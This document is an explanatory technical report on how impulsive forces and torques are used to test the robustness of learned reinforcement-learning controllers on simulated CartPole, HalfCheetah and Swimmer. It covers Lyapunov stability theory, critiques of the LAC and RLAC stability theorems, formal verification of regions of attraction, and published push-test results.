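# How sudden forces and torques are used to test the robustness of learned controllers

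## Learned controllers, the simulated machines and the idea of a push test

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from equations of motion. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule by trying commands, receiving a score for them, and adjusting the rule so that commands with better scores become more likely. Most of this training happens in a simulator, because it is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous on real hardware.

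A push test checks a finished controller. Researchers let the controller run the simulated machine, apply a brief force or torque that it did not command, and record whether the machine recovers. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports tests with impulsive disturbances of this kind, as well as constant and periodic ones, on several simulated machines. How much a result shows about the controller's reliability depends on the training, the machine and the push.

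### How a policy learns in a simulator

Training proceeds in time steps. At each step the controller receives the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and returns a command, also called an action. The simulator then computes the next state and a cost for that step. An episode is a sequence of steps from a starting state to a stopping point. When it ends, the simulator resets the machine and starts a new one.

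This report uses "policy" and "controller" interchangeably for the learned rule, which is usually a neural network. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws each command from that curve. This randomness makes the policy try commands during training that it would otherwise never try.

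Training aims for a low cumulative cost, the sum of the costs over an episode. Many papers instead maximise the return, the sum of rewards, which are costs with the opposite sign. Algorithms usually discount future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t. Han and colleagues chose a γ of 0.995, so a cost 200 steps ahead counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

Two learning algorithms recur as baselines, and *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) describes both. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much the policy changes in each update, so one misleading batch of episodes does less damage. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from stored experience and rewards varied commands as well as success, so the policy keeps exploring.

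The classical baseline is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which involves no learning. An engineer writes down a linear model of the machine, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, where x is the state and u the command, and picks a cost function that is quadratic in both. A standard calculation then gives the matrix K for which the rule u = Kx minimizes this function under the linear model. For a balancing pole, that model is accurate only when the pole is nearly upright.

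### Good scores and unvisited states

A policy learns from the states it visits during training. In the standard CartPole task, in which a cart balances a pole, every episode starts with all four state variables within 0.05 of zero, and a competent policy keeps them near that range. Apart from falls early in training, the policy therefore visits many states in which the pole is nearly upright and very few in which the cart is moving fast under a leaning pole. Its final score mostly reflects how it handles the nearly upright states. The network still outputs a command in the rarer states, but training has done little to make that command a good one.

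*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) proves that, in the linear case, a controller trained from a limited set of starting states does not extrapolate to unseen ones without enough exploration. Under a controller K, a state x moves to (A + BK)x at the next step. Some choices of K send every training state straight to zero, which gives a perfect training cost, but give no useful correction to states at right angles to the training set. The machine's own motion can make extrapolation possible if it carries the state into new directions during training.

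For neural networks on nonlinear machines, the evidence is experimental and supports the same conclusion. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) found that the standard training and testing set-ups produce "trajectory-centric" policies, which work along one habitual path. Training from more varied starting states gave policies that could recover from large perturbations, though the evidence for this recovery is a video demonstration. In a similar comparison on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that a broader range of starting states made the policies more robust but slowed learning. Noise has a related effect. In *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), the performance of standard baselines on HalfCheetah fell quickly as random errors in the state or the commands grew, and fell most when training had included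 no such errors.

Two policies can have nearly equal scores and behave very differently after a push. This happened in the 2019 CartPole experiments of Han and colleagues, where three learning algorithms reached similar cumulative costs in training but the resulting policies fell at very different rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, argues that stability is a property of the motion and can't be inferred from the cumulative cost. A stable controller may have a high cumulative cost.

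Pushing the machine is one way to get it into unfamiliar states. But a hard enough push leads to states from which no controller could recover, and a fall from such a state is not evidence against the policy. Push tests have no built-in way to identify these states. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) avoids the problem by starting the policy under test from states taken from the successful runs of other, independently trained policies. Another policy went on to do well from each of these states, so a failure is unlikely to be because the state was unrecoverable.

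### CartPole, HalfCheetah and Swimmer

All three machines come from Gym and its successor Gymnasium, open libraries of simulated tasks. The push tests use modified versions.

CartPole is a cart on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. Nothing drives the hinge, so the controller can keep the pole up only by moving the cart underneath it. In the official version, which the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents, the only commands are a fixed push to the left and a fixed push to the right. Each step earns one point, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The version in the push tests allows any force between −20 and 20 and widens the limits to 20 degrees and 10 units. Its cost per step is

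c = (x/10)² + 20(θ/20°)²

where x is the cart's position and θ the pole's angle. A pole at its limit therefore costs twenty times as much as a cart at its limit.

HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* lists nine body parts and six motorised joints, in the thighs, shins and feet. Swimmer is a chain of three links with motors at its two joints, and it moves by pushing against a viscous fluid. In the standard versions, both machines should travel as fast as they can for 1,000 steps. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) sets out modified versions in which they should hold a target speed of 1, and each step is penalised by (v − 1)², where v is the forward speed. Recovery can then be defined as a return to the target speed.

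| Version used in push tests | Numbers in the state | Command | Target | Steps | Can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | one force, −20 to 20 | pole upright, cart at centre | 250 | yes |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | six torques, −1 to 1 | speed of 1 | 200 | no |
| Swimmer | 8 | two torques, −1 to 1 | speed of 1 | 250 | no |

The last column matters for how researchers measure success. When a CartPole policy fails, the episode ends and cost stops accumulating, so a policy that fails at once can have a lower total cost than one that keeps the pole up with difficulty. Han and colleagues therefore measured the death rate, the share of test episodes in which the machine falls or leaves its permitted range.

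HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such event. A HalfCheetah on its back goes on accumulating cost until step 200, so researchers compare cumulative costs. But cumulative cost can't always distinguish a controller that recovers from one that doesn't. A HalfCheetah that stands still for 50 steps and then runs perfectly has a total cost of 50, and so does one that never recovers and runs at half the target speed for the whole episode.

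### Force, torque and impulse

A force pushes in a straight line and is measured in newtons. A torque twists about a joint and equals a force multiplied by its distance from the axis, in newton-metres. An impulse is a force multiplied by the time it lasts, in newton-seconds, and equals the change in momentum that the force causes. Any brief push is also called an impulse.

The size of a push depends on how long the force lasts as well as its magnitude, so a reported magnitude is not enough on its own. Suppose a force of 100 newtons hits the cart for a single time step. In the OCaml package *fehu*, a third-party copy of the standard CartPole, a step lasts 0.02 seconds and the cart and pole have a combined mass of 1.1 kilograms. The impulse is 100 × 0.02 = 2 newton-seconds, and the centre of mass gains 2/1.1, or about 1.8 metres per second. A controller that can apply at most 20 newtons needs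 at least five steps to deliver the same impulse in the other direction, while the pole is tipping. If the 100-newton force lasts two steps, the impulse doubles.

Disturbances also differ in their timing. The 2019 CartPole test applied a single impulse at step 100, and the controller then had the rest of the episode to settle. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, also used periodic impulses, repeated at a fixed interval. If the interval is short, the next impulse arrives before the machine has settled, so a controller that recovers slowly can fail. The paper calls these repeated impulses "persistent disturbances", a term that elsewhere suggests a continuous force.

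A step disturbance switches on and stays on, like a steady wind, so the controller has to find a new balance against it. Continuous noise changes at random from one time step to the next and averages roughly zero. Glossop and colleagues tested all of these on CartPole except the periodic impulse. The nearest equivalents they tested were sawtooth and triangle waves. Their one-off impulse began two time steps into the episode and lasted two time steps.

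### Pushes, faulty commands and faulty sensors

Glossop and colleagues distinguish three places where a disturbance can enter. An external disturbance acts on the body of the machine; in their tests, this was a tap on the top of the pole. An action disturbance is a difference between the command and what the motor does. An observation disturbance makes the measured state wrong, which does harm only when the controller reacts to it.

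A push on the cart acts exactly where the motor does, so it is physically equivalent to an extra command. In practice, external pushes and faulty commands differ in how large they can be. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds noise to the command and then clips the result to the motor's normal range, so the disturbed command can never exceed what the motor could do. The CartPole pushes of 2019 had magnitudes of 80 to 120, four to six times the largest permitted command. A paper's label doesn't reliably show which kind of disturbance it tested. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* adds a random number to the commands every 50 steps in its HalfCheetah and Swimmer tests and calls this an external disturbance.

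### Reasons for pushing

The obvious reason for a push test is that real machines get pushed. Han and colleagues compared the impulse on their cart to a sudden hit or a strong wind.

A less obvious reason to apply forces is that they can stand in for errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulated machine has mass m and the real one has mass m + d. Newton's law for the real machine is (m + d)a = F, where a is the acceleration and F the force, and this rearranges to ma = F − da. The real machine therefore moves as the simulated one would under an extra force of −da. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) builds on this idea by training a policy against a second policy that applies forces. It gives the example of unexpectedly high friction, which amounts to extra forces at the points of contact, opposing the motion.

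The argument is sound, but it supports brief pushes less well than it might seem. Unlike a single shove at step 100, the extra force −da is present whenever the machine accelerates, and it changes with the motion. Researchers seem to recognise this, since they often test changed masses separately. In *Learning When to Act*, for instance, a classical controller failed on CartPole without any push when the true mass was 0.7 times the mass in its model.

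Push tests in simulation are also easy to repeat and to run in large numbers. Han and colleagues ran 500 test episodes with policies from ten training runs per learning algorithm, which would have broken many poles on hardware. A simulator can give every controller the same starting state and the same push, so that differences in outcome come from the controllers.

The last reason comes from control engineering, where the response to an impulse is a standard way to describe a system. For a linear system the description is complete, because any disturbance is a series of small impulses and the response to the series is the sum of the responses to each. If h(k) is the response k steps after a unit impulse, and w(t) is the disturbance at time t, then the output, starting from rest, is y(t) = Σ h(k)w(t − k). The response to one clean push would then be enough to predict the effect of wind, noise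 or any other disturbance.

Learned controllers on these machines do not have this property. The motors have limits, gravity exerts more torque on a pole the further it leans, and the network itself is nonlinear, so doubling a push may not double its effect. A CartPole that recovers from a push of 100 newtons may fall at 110. Drawing a wider conclusion from a recovery requires an argument about how the machine behaves between and beyond the pushes tested. Control theory has tools for making that argument, chiefly Lyapunov functions and bounds on disturbance gain.

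## What stability theory says about recovery from a push

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

After training, the policy π and the machine's physics f determine how the state changes: x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)). Here x is the state's deviation from the target, so the target is x = 0. The target is asymptotically stable if a machine that starts close to it stays close and eventually returns to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine returns.

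Nobody can simulate every starting state. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this in 1892, using a function V that assigns each state a number resembling energy. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, give the standard conditions:

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

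If a continuous V meets these conditions, the target is asymptotically stable. The proof requires checking only single steps, not the machine's whole path back. The machine may still move away from the target for a while, as a marble in a bowl rolls through the bottom and up the other side even while losing energy to friction.

A stronger version of the conditions also sets a speed of return. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, an algorithm for training stabilising controllers, use

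α₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂‖x‖² and V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − α₃)V(x_t),

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target and α₃ lies between 0 and 1. Applying the second condition t times and converting V back into distance gives

‖x_t‖ ≤ √(α₂/α₁) · (1 − α₃)^{t/2} · ‖x_0‖.

This is called exponential stability. With α₃ = 0.05, V halves about every 14 steps. Because of the square root, the bound allows the machine to move farther from the target before converging, up to ten times its starting distance if α₂ is 100 times α₁.

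### A single push is a new starting state

The policies in these tests have no memory, so the command depends only on the current state. The simulated physics has no memory either. Once the force stops, the rest of the run is therefore the same as a fresh run from the state the push left the machine in, so an impulse test amounts to testing the controller from different starting states.

For CartPole, the new starting state is easy to calculate from the equations of motion. In the earlier example, a force of 100 newtons acts for one step of 0.02 seconds on the standard cart and pole, which start at rest with the pole upright. The cart gains about 1.95 metres per second, and the pole starts to tip the other way at about 2.9 radians per second. The position and the angle have not yet changed. If the controller recovers, it can handle this combination of speeds.

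Doubling the force on the cart doubles the speeds of both the cart and the pole, so varying the force produces starting states that lie on a single line through a four-dimensional space. If the system is at rest, no push on the cart can make the cart move right while the pole also tips right. A test with forces from 80 to 120 newtons covers a short stretch of that line, with small deviations due to differences in the state just before the push.

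The death rate also measures something slightly different from the region of attraction. A CartPole episode has 150 steps left after a push at step 100, and a pole that swings from side to side for all 150 without settling counts as a recovery. The push counts as causing a death if the pole leans to 25 degrees, even if the controller would have brought it back.

HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no single target state, because their joints keep moving even when they travel at the target speed. The relevant region of attraction surrounds a whole repeating motion, and whether a push leaves the machine inside that region may depend on when in the stride the push occurs.

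### Repeated pushes and the speed of recovery

Asymptotic stability has no deadline, but periodic impulses impose one of T steps, the interval between pushes. Let V be the value just after a push, r = 1 − α₃ the factor by which V shrinks per step, and d the most that one push can add to V. Then

V_next ≤ r^T V + d.

Each push adds at most d to V, and the effect of earlier pushes shrinks by a factor of r^T between pushes. Summing the series gives an upper bound of d/(1 − r^T). With r = 0.95 and T = 20, r^T is about 0.36 and V settles below about 1.56d. If the pushes come every 5 steps instead, the bound is about 4.4d.

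This works only where V shrinks at that rate. If it does so for all states with V below some value c, a machine at its target recovers from any single push with d < c. It is guaranteed to survive endless pushes only if d is below about 0.64c when T = 20, or about 0.23c when T = 5.

The value of d has to be the largest increase in V that a push can cause anywhere in the region, and measuring the increase from rest will give too small a value. If V is quadratic, a push adds more to V when the machine is already moving in the direction of the push, just as a shove adds more energy to a swing that is already moving away. If a push from rest adds e to V, then with r = 0.95 and T = 20, repeated pushes at the worst moments could raise V to about 6.2e.

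*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* criticises earlier Lyapunov-based learning methods because they guarantee convergence only in infinite time. This is a serious gap for periodic impulses, since a guarantee without a convergence rate doesn't give a value for r.

### The LAC theorem

The Lyapunov conditions are inequalities that must hold at every state, and checking them normally requires a model of the machine. Most reinforcement learning algorithms have only recorded steps to work from. Han and colleagues (2020) propose replacing the infinitely many inequalities with a single inequality between averages. Their algorithm, Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), trains a policy together with a neural network for the Lyapunov function L.

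They call a system stable in mean cost if the expected cost at step t tends to zero from every starting state whose cost is at most some b. They make two main assumptions. The controlled machine must be ergodic, which means that it approaches the same long-run distribution of states, q, wherever it starts. And training must have some chance of starting from every state with cost at most b. The theorem then guarantees stability in mean cost if there are positive constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ such that

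α₁c(s) ≤ L(s) ≤ α₂c(s) for every state s, and

E_μ[L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −α₃ E_μ[c(s)],

where s′ is the state one step after s, and E_μ is the average over all the states visited in an endless run.

The difficulty is in μ. As the proof itself notes, μ is the same distribution as q. If s has the long-run distribution, so does s′, because that is what makes the distribution a long-run one. L(s′) and L(s) then have the same average, provided it is finite, and the left side is zero for every choice of L. What remains is

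0 ≤ −α₃ E_q[c(s)].

Costs are never negative, so the condition holds only when the long-run average cost is zero. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that if the cost is zero in the long run, the expected cost tends to zero. This is true, but L adds nothing to it, because whenever any L meets the condition, L = c does too. An ordinary Lyapunov function can be used to predict where the motion ends by checking single steps, whereas checking the averaged condition requires already knowing where the motion ends.

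Much of the rest comes from the assumptions. If the machine is ergodic, the pole can't stay up forever from one starting state and end up on the floor from another. Finding out whether this can happen is a large part of the purpose of a push test. The assumption about starting states is also hard to meet on CartPole. The cost doesn't depend on speed, so some low-cost states have very high speeds, and training that starts only from slow, nearly upright states doesn't cover them.

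Another problem is that the proof assumes the probability density of the state stays below a fixed bound. If a machine converges to a point, all the probability gathers there and the density grows without limit, so the assumption contradicts the conclusion.

### Noise and stored data

A system with persistent noise can't meet the LAC condition, however good its controller. Suppose the controller halves the error at each step, but random noise with variance σ² is added: x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + noise. The error's variance settles at σ²/(1 − 0.25), about 1.33σ². The long-run cost is therefore positive, so no L satisfies the condition. LAC also adds noise during training, through a constraint that sets a minimum randomness for the policy's commands.

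Control theorists usually deal with noise by adding a constant k and requiring E[L(s′)] − L(s) ≤ −α₃c(s) + k at every state. Averaging over the long-run distribution q then gives E_q[c] ≤ k/α₃. This bounds the average error without requiring it to vanish, which is a more realistic goal for a machine exposed to wind.

In practice, LAC averages L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c over batches of stored steps from finite episodes, rather than computing the long-run average. The condition then has some meaning, because L can fall over a finite episode. Over one complete episode, the changes in L add up to its last value minus its first, so a negative average means that the total cost was less than the fall in L divided by α₃.

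But LAC averages the change in L over many episodes, so nine episodes in which L falls by 10 outweigh one in which it rises by 50, even if the machine fell in that one. States that follow a hard push are rare or absent in the stored data, so they have almost no influence on the average.

The stored steps also come from earlier versions of the policy. Zhang and colleagues give less weight to sequences that the current policy would be unlikely to produce. This makes the average more relevant to the current policy, though it is still an average. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods for learning a neural Lyapunov function directly could use only data from the current policy.

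Even so, LAC's penalty on rising L may well produce policies that recover better. The evidence for this comes from the push experiments, and the theorem adds little to it.

### The finite-sample result of 2026

Later work has kept the averaged condition. The 2023 paper on optimal-time stability uses a variant, with −k E[L(s) − λL(s′)] on the right side and λ below 1. In the long run this becomes 0 ≤ −k(1 − λ)E[L], which again holds only if the average of L is zero. The paper also bounds the error from using runs of T steps instead of infinitely long ones, which shrinks as T grows.

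In March 2026, Han and colleagues took up the problem of limited data. They acknowledge that the earlier result "theoretically requires a tremendous, if not infinite, number of samples". Their new theorem uses M runs of T steps each and caps the cost at a value c̄. They also assume that the state distribution approaches its long-run form at a minimum speed, described by a constant γ between 0 and 1. The theorem has two conditions on the data:

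- the average of L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c over all the runs is at most −ε, for some positive ε;
- T ≥ (b₁/ε)^{1/(1−γ)}, where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄.

If both conditions hold, the system is stable with probability at least 1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2T^{γ−1}b₁)/b₂)²), where b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄. More runs and longer runs raise this lower bound.

No data can satisfy both conditions. Over a run, the changes in L add up to its last value minus its first. L stays between 0 and α₂c̄, so the average in the first condition can't be lower than −α₂c̄/T. It can therefore reach −ε only if the run lasts at most α₂c̄/ε steps. The second condition requires at least b₁/ε steps, which is already more than that, and the exponent raises the requirement further. L can fall at this average rate only in runs too short to represent the long run.

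The paper's CartPole experiment used c̄ = 1000, α₃ = 0.005 and ε = 0.0001, and the form of L makes α₂ at least 0.01. With these values, the second condition requires at least 150,000 steps per run, but training used 250.

Even a repaired theorem would cover few pushes. In this experiment, the pole's angle and both speeds start within 0.05 of zero, so the assumption about starting states holds only within a distance of 0.05 from the target. The 100-newton push in the example above leaves the machine about 70 times that distance from the target. In simulations without pushes, the new algorithm settled the cart and pole from several starting positions, while the standard algorithm REINFORCE left the cart off target and the pole oscillating.

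Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021), in *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, found an error in another stability proof for learned controllers. The proof concerns an influential scheme, unrelated to LAC, that adds a correction to the policy's command to guarantee stability. It assumes that the correction always has a stabilising effect, but that effect can have either sign. In their counterexample, the policy is already optimal, and a strong enough correction makes the Lyapunov function rise in some states.

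A more promising approach is to treat a trained L as a candidate and check it afterwards. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) cites the 2020 LAC paper as one way to train such a candidate. The 2026 paper's certificate depends on an estimated decrease of L throughout a region, and it explicitly allows for errors in the estimate and in the policy's input. The guarantee applies only to a policy that is no longer learning.

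### Disturbance gain and the RLAC theorem

A region of attraction describes what happens after a push has ended. For wind or vibration, which don't end, engineers use the disturbance gain. Start the machine at its target, apply a disturbance w, record the error z, and compare their total sizes:

gain = the largest value of √(Σ‖z_t‖²) / √(Σ‖w_t‖²) over all disturbances of finite total size.

H-infinity control designs controllers that keep this ratio below a chosen level. The gain is the largest value of the ratio over all disturbances, so the ratio for an impulse may be lower. In the system x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t, a unit impulse produces errors of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the ratio is about 2.3. A long, steady push produces an error ten times the size of the push, and the gain is 10. For a linear system, an engineer can calculate the gain from the full response to the impulse, but a score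 that records only the total size of the error would understate it by a factor of more than four.

Robust Lyapunov actor-critic (RLAC), which Han and colleagues introduced in 2019, aims to limit a similar gain, measured with the cost and the unsquared size of w. Its theorem requires

E[L(s′) − L(s)] < E[η‖w‖ − (α₃ + 1)c]

for all starting distributions with expected cost at most k₁ and all disturbances with ‖w‖ ≤ k₂. The conclusion is that the gain is at most η/(α₃ + 1).

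The averages are again over an endless run, so the left side is zero. This time the inequality still keeps the average cost below η/(α₃ + 1) times the average disturbance, which is a meaningful limit for wind or periodic impulses. With no disturbance, the strict inequality would require a negative average cost, which is impossible, but changing "<" to "≤" fixes this.

For a single impulse, the theorem's proof fails at the step from averages to totals. Over an endless run, the impulse's average size is zero, and so is the average cost if the machine recovers. The inequality then becomes 0 ≤ 0, which puts no limit on the total cost of the recovery.

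Any gain bound for CartPole must have a limit k₂ on the size of the disturbance, because no controller restricted to 20 newtons can keep the pole up after an arbitrarily hard push. RLAC trains its policy against disturbances of at most 5, so during training it could not have checked the condition for the test impulses of 80 to 120, which were 16 to 24 times as large.

### Verified regions of attraction

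Formal verification checks the original requirement that V fall at every state in a region. A typical verifier divides the region into small boxes and calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the change in V within each box. If the bound is negative, no state in the box can violate the requirement. Otherwise, the verifier divides the box further or finds a violation.

Proving that V falls throughout a region X does not prove that the machine stays in X, because it might leave in one step. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep only the states in X where V is below some c < c*. Here c* is the smallest value of V over a set of states outside X that includes every one the machine could reach from X in one step. To leave this smaller region, the machine would have to raise V to at least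 c, which it cannot do because V falls on every step that starts in X.

The result covers every push that leaves the machine inside the region, including combinations of size, direction and timing that no one has tested. If the verifier also proves a rate of decrease, the bound for periodic impulses follows without simulation.

Even a large sample of states can't prove that a stability condition holds everywhere. Long and colleagues took policies already trained to swing up and balance a pole on a cart and tested a relaxed condition, which requires a weighted average of the Lyapunov function V over the next 20 steps to be below its present value. All one million sampled states passed. That is strong evidence, but if states that fail the condition made up one ten-millionth of the space, a million random samples would miss them about nine times in ten.

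For formal proofs, Long and colleagues used simpler problems and trained new controllers together with their Lyapunov functions. Allowing the Lyapunov function to rise temporarily within a three-step window increased the volume of the pendulum's certified region from 42.9 to 89.6, but verification took longer. The largest system they verified was a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables.

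A certified region can also be far smaller than the region from which the controller actually recovers. In *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, Osinenko (2026) tested an adaptive cart-pole controller, built from a known model, from 600 random starting states, many with the pole hanging down. The controller brought the pole upright and settled every time. The proven region has a radius of at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, so any push worth testing would move the system outside it. Osinenko describes this figure as extremely conservative and not a practical estimate of the true region.

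The same study shows that small samples can miss rare failures. A variant that updated its command less often passed all 20 development starts, but in the next 300 it did not meet the required decrease on one run, although the pole still settled. A continuous-time version failed on one of 200 starts.

The gap between the proven and the real region is usually less extreme. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) verified a controller that levitates an iron ball with a magnet, and found that V also falls in states well beyond the certified region. States very close to the target are hard to verify because V barely changes there, and small numerical tolerances can hide a violation. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) offers a method that includes these states. Since learned policies often settle near the target and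 not exactly on it, Long and colleagues leave out a small region around it, which matters little for a push test.

Computation is the main obstacle to proving stability for larger machines. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, prove that checking a common type of neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every case. Their program divides the state space into the pieces on which the network is linear and checks each one. The number of pieces can grow very fast with the size of the network.

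A proof also holds only for the model it uses. Hyperlyve works with the exact equations of motion. A stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar drone with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which makes verification easier. A proof for that system applies to the real drone only if someone also bounds the network's error in imitating the equations.

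Long and colleagues have not yet applied their method to high-dimensional machines such as humanoids. HalfCheetah is simpler than a humanoid, but its state has 17 numbers, compared with six for the drone, and its motion changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground.

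## Fixed impulses on CartPole, HalfCheetah and Swimmer

Most of the evidence that RLAC and LAC produce controllers that recover from hard pushes comes from two papers by Han and colleagues. They tested RLAC in 2019 with a single push on CartPole, and LAC in 2020 with repeated pushes on CartPole, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and other simulated systems. In both papers, they fixed the size and timing of the pushes beforehand and used a simple rule to set the direction.

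### A single push on CartPole

RLAC trains a policy, a Lyapunov function and a third network, the disturber, which applies a force to the cart. The disturber is rewarded for raising the cost and penalized for the force it uses, so it learns to push where a small force does a lot of harm. During training, its force was limited to 5 and the policy's to 20.

The test pushes were far harder. Each episode started with the cart within 5 units of the centre and the other three state variables within 0.2 of zero. The controller had 100 steps to settle the cart-pole. At step 100, a force of between 80 and 120 pushed the cart away from the centre for one time step. The episode then ran to step 250 unless the cart-pole failed first. Han and colleagues recorded the death rate at each magnitude.

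Han and colleagues compared RLAC with four baselines. One was SAC, trained without any disturbance. Another was Pinto and colleagues' robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trained against an adversary whose force also could not exceed 5. The original RARL used a different learning algorithm, which Han and colleagues replaced with SAC, making RARL easier to compare with the SAC baseline. The other two were LQR and model predictive control (MPC). At every step, MPC uses a model to work out the best sequence of commands for a short period ahead, then applies only the first.

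The paper's phrase "evaluated equally for 500 episodes" could mean 500 test episodes for each of a learning algorithm's ten policies or 500 split among the ten.

RLAC had the lowest death rate at every magnitude. Han and colleagues describe it as far better than SAC and RARL, and also better than LQR and MPC. Their introduction makes the stronger claim that the other methods "fail almost surely" under these impulses. The paper shows the death rates only as curves, so the ranking is better supported than any exact figure for the gap between methods.

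The comparison with RARL is the most informative because RLAC adds both an adversary and a Lyapunov function to plain SAC, whereas RARL has only the adversary. RARL did much worse than RLAC, so training against small forces probably doesn't explain RLAC's result by itself. But the Lyapunov function isn't the only other difference, because RLAC evaluates a state by its costs over the next ten steps and SAC by its costs over hundreds. This difference matters in the later LAC experiments.

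The win over LQR and MPC is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues point out that both baselines have full information about the model, but the model is linear. Linearisation is unlikely to be the main problem, since it overstates gravity's torque on a pole at 20 degrees by only about 2 percent. LQR is more likely to be handicapped because its formula ignores the motor's limit. After a hard push, it may compute a force of 60 when the motor can supply only 20. MPC can plan around such a limit if its designer includes it. The paper lists RLAC's settings in detail but not the cost weights of LQR or the planning period of MPC, so it's hard to tell how strong these baselines were.

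Han and colleagues also tested the same policies without pushes, by changing the pole's length and the cart's mass. The length ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 and the mass from 0.4 to 2.0, compared with 0.5 and 1 in training. They ran 100 episodes at each of 171 combinations. RLAC had no deaths in most combinations. Its total cost was slightly higher than that of SAC and RARL, which the researchers attribute to its episodes lasting longer. RARL again had a lower death rate than SAC. All three learned controllers did better than LQR except when the pole was short and the cart light.

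### Repeated pushes on several machines

The 2020 LAC experiments used a series of pushes instead of a single one, each opposing the controller's current command. Han and colleagues ran 100 trials at each magnitude, but again did not make clear whether each policy had its own 100. The table includes FetchReach, a task in which a simulated robot arm has to move its gripper to a target, because it is the clearest case of no difference.

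| Machine | Disturbance | Magnitudes | Largest command | Measure | LAC compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | force on the cart | 80 to 150 | 20 | death rate | much better |
| HalfCheetah | torque on each joint | 0.2 to 2.0 | 1 | cumulative cost | similar at small magnitudes, better at large ones |
| Swimmer | torque on each joint | 0.2 to 1.0 | 1 | cumulative cost | clearly better |
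| FetchReach | torque on each joint | 0.2 to 2.0 | 1 | cumulative cost | similar throughout |

On CartPole, LAC had a much lower death rate than SAC and LQR. Unlike RLAC's policies, LAC's were trained without disturbances, so LAC's result is better evidence that something in the Lyapunov-based training itself helps with recovery. Neither paper compares LAC with RLAC directly.

Using a Lyapunov function in the algorithm does not guarantee robustness, however. The 2020 comparison included a version of safe proximal policy optimisation (SPPO), which also uses Lyapunov's method, but its policies could hardly withstand any disturbance in every experiment. Han and colleagues note that SPPO was designed to keep a safety cost below a limit, and that they had adapted it for a different purpose.

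On HalfCheetah, SAC and LAC both coped with small torques, and LAC was more reliable with larger ones. A HalfCheetah that stands still for the whole episode has a total cost of 200. The cost axis of the plot in the May 2020 version of the paper runs to 250, so the plot can show controllers that do worse than standing still.

A conventional position controller underneath the learned policy may explain the FetchReach result. Han and colleagues describe the policy's commands as joint torques. But Staa (2024), who re-examined the LAC experiments in *Stability guarantees for learning based effort control in rigid robotics manipulators*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lists them as displacements of the gripper, which the position controller carries out. Staa suggests that this controller already rejects the disturbances, which leaves little for the policy to do.

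Swimmer appears only in the final version of the paper, where the difference between LAC and SAC "becomes obvious" for it, as it does for Minitaur, a four-legged robot, and for a simulated gene network in which the controller steers a protein's concentration. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to these systems being more vulnerable to disturbances. This is not an obvious explanation for Swimmer, because it can't fall over and the fluid around it damps unwanted motion, whereas a HalfCheetah can end up on its back. A lasting rise in Swimmer's cost would more likely mean that the policy failed to resume its swimming stroke.

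Swimmer is still better evidence than Minitaur because SAC and LAC had similar costs there at the end of training, and the gap appeared only when the torques were applied. On Minitaur, SAC had already learned a poorer solution during training, so its cost in the push test would likely be higher even if the pushes affected both controllers equally.

### The horizon of the Lyapunov function

In a separate CartPole experiment in the 2020 paper, Han and colleagues used a single push of 80 to 150 at step 100 to compare different targets for the Lyapunov network L. On CartPole, L predicts the sum of costs from the current step to N steps ahead, where N is the horizon. They trained policies with N = 5, 10, 15 and 20, and with an infinite horizon, for which L predicts the discounted sum of all future costs.

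All the versions reached similar costs in training, but those with longer horizons were less robust in the push test. The 2019 experiment had the same pattern, but here the policies came from one algorithm with one setting changed.

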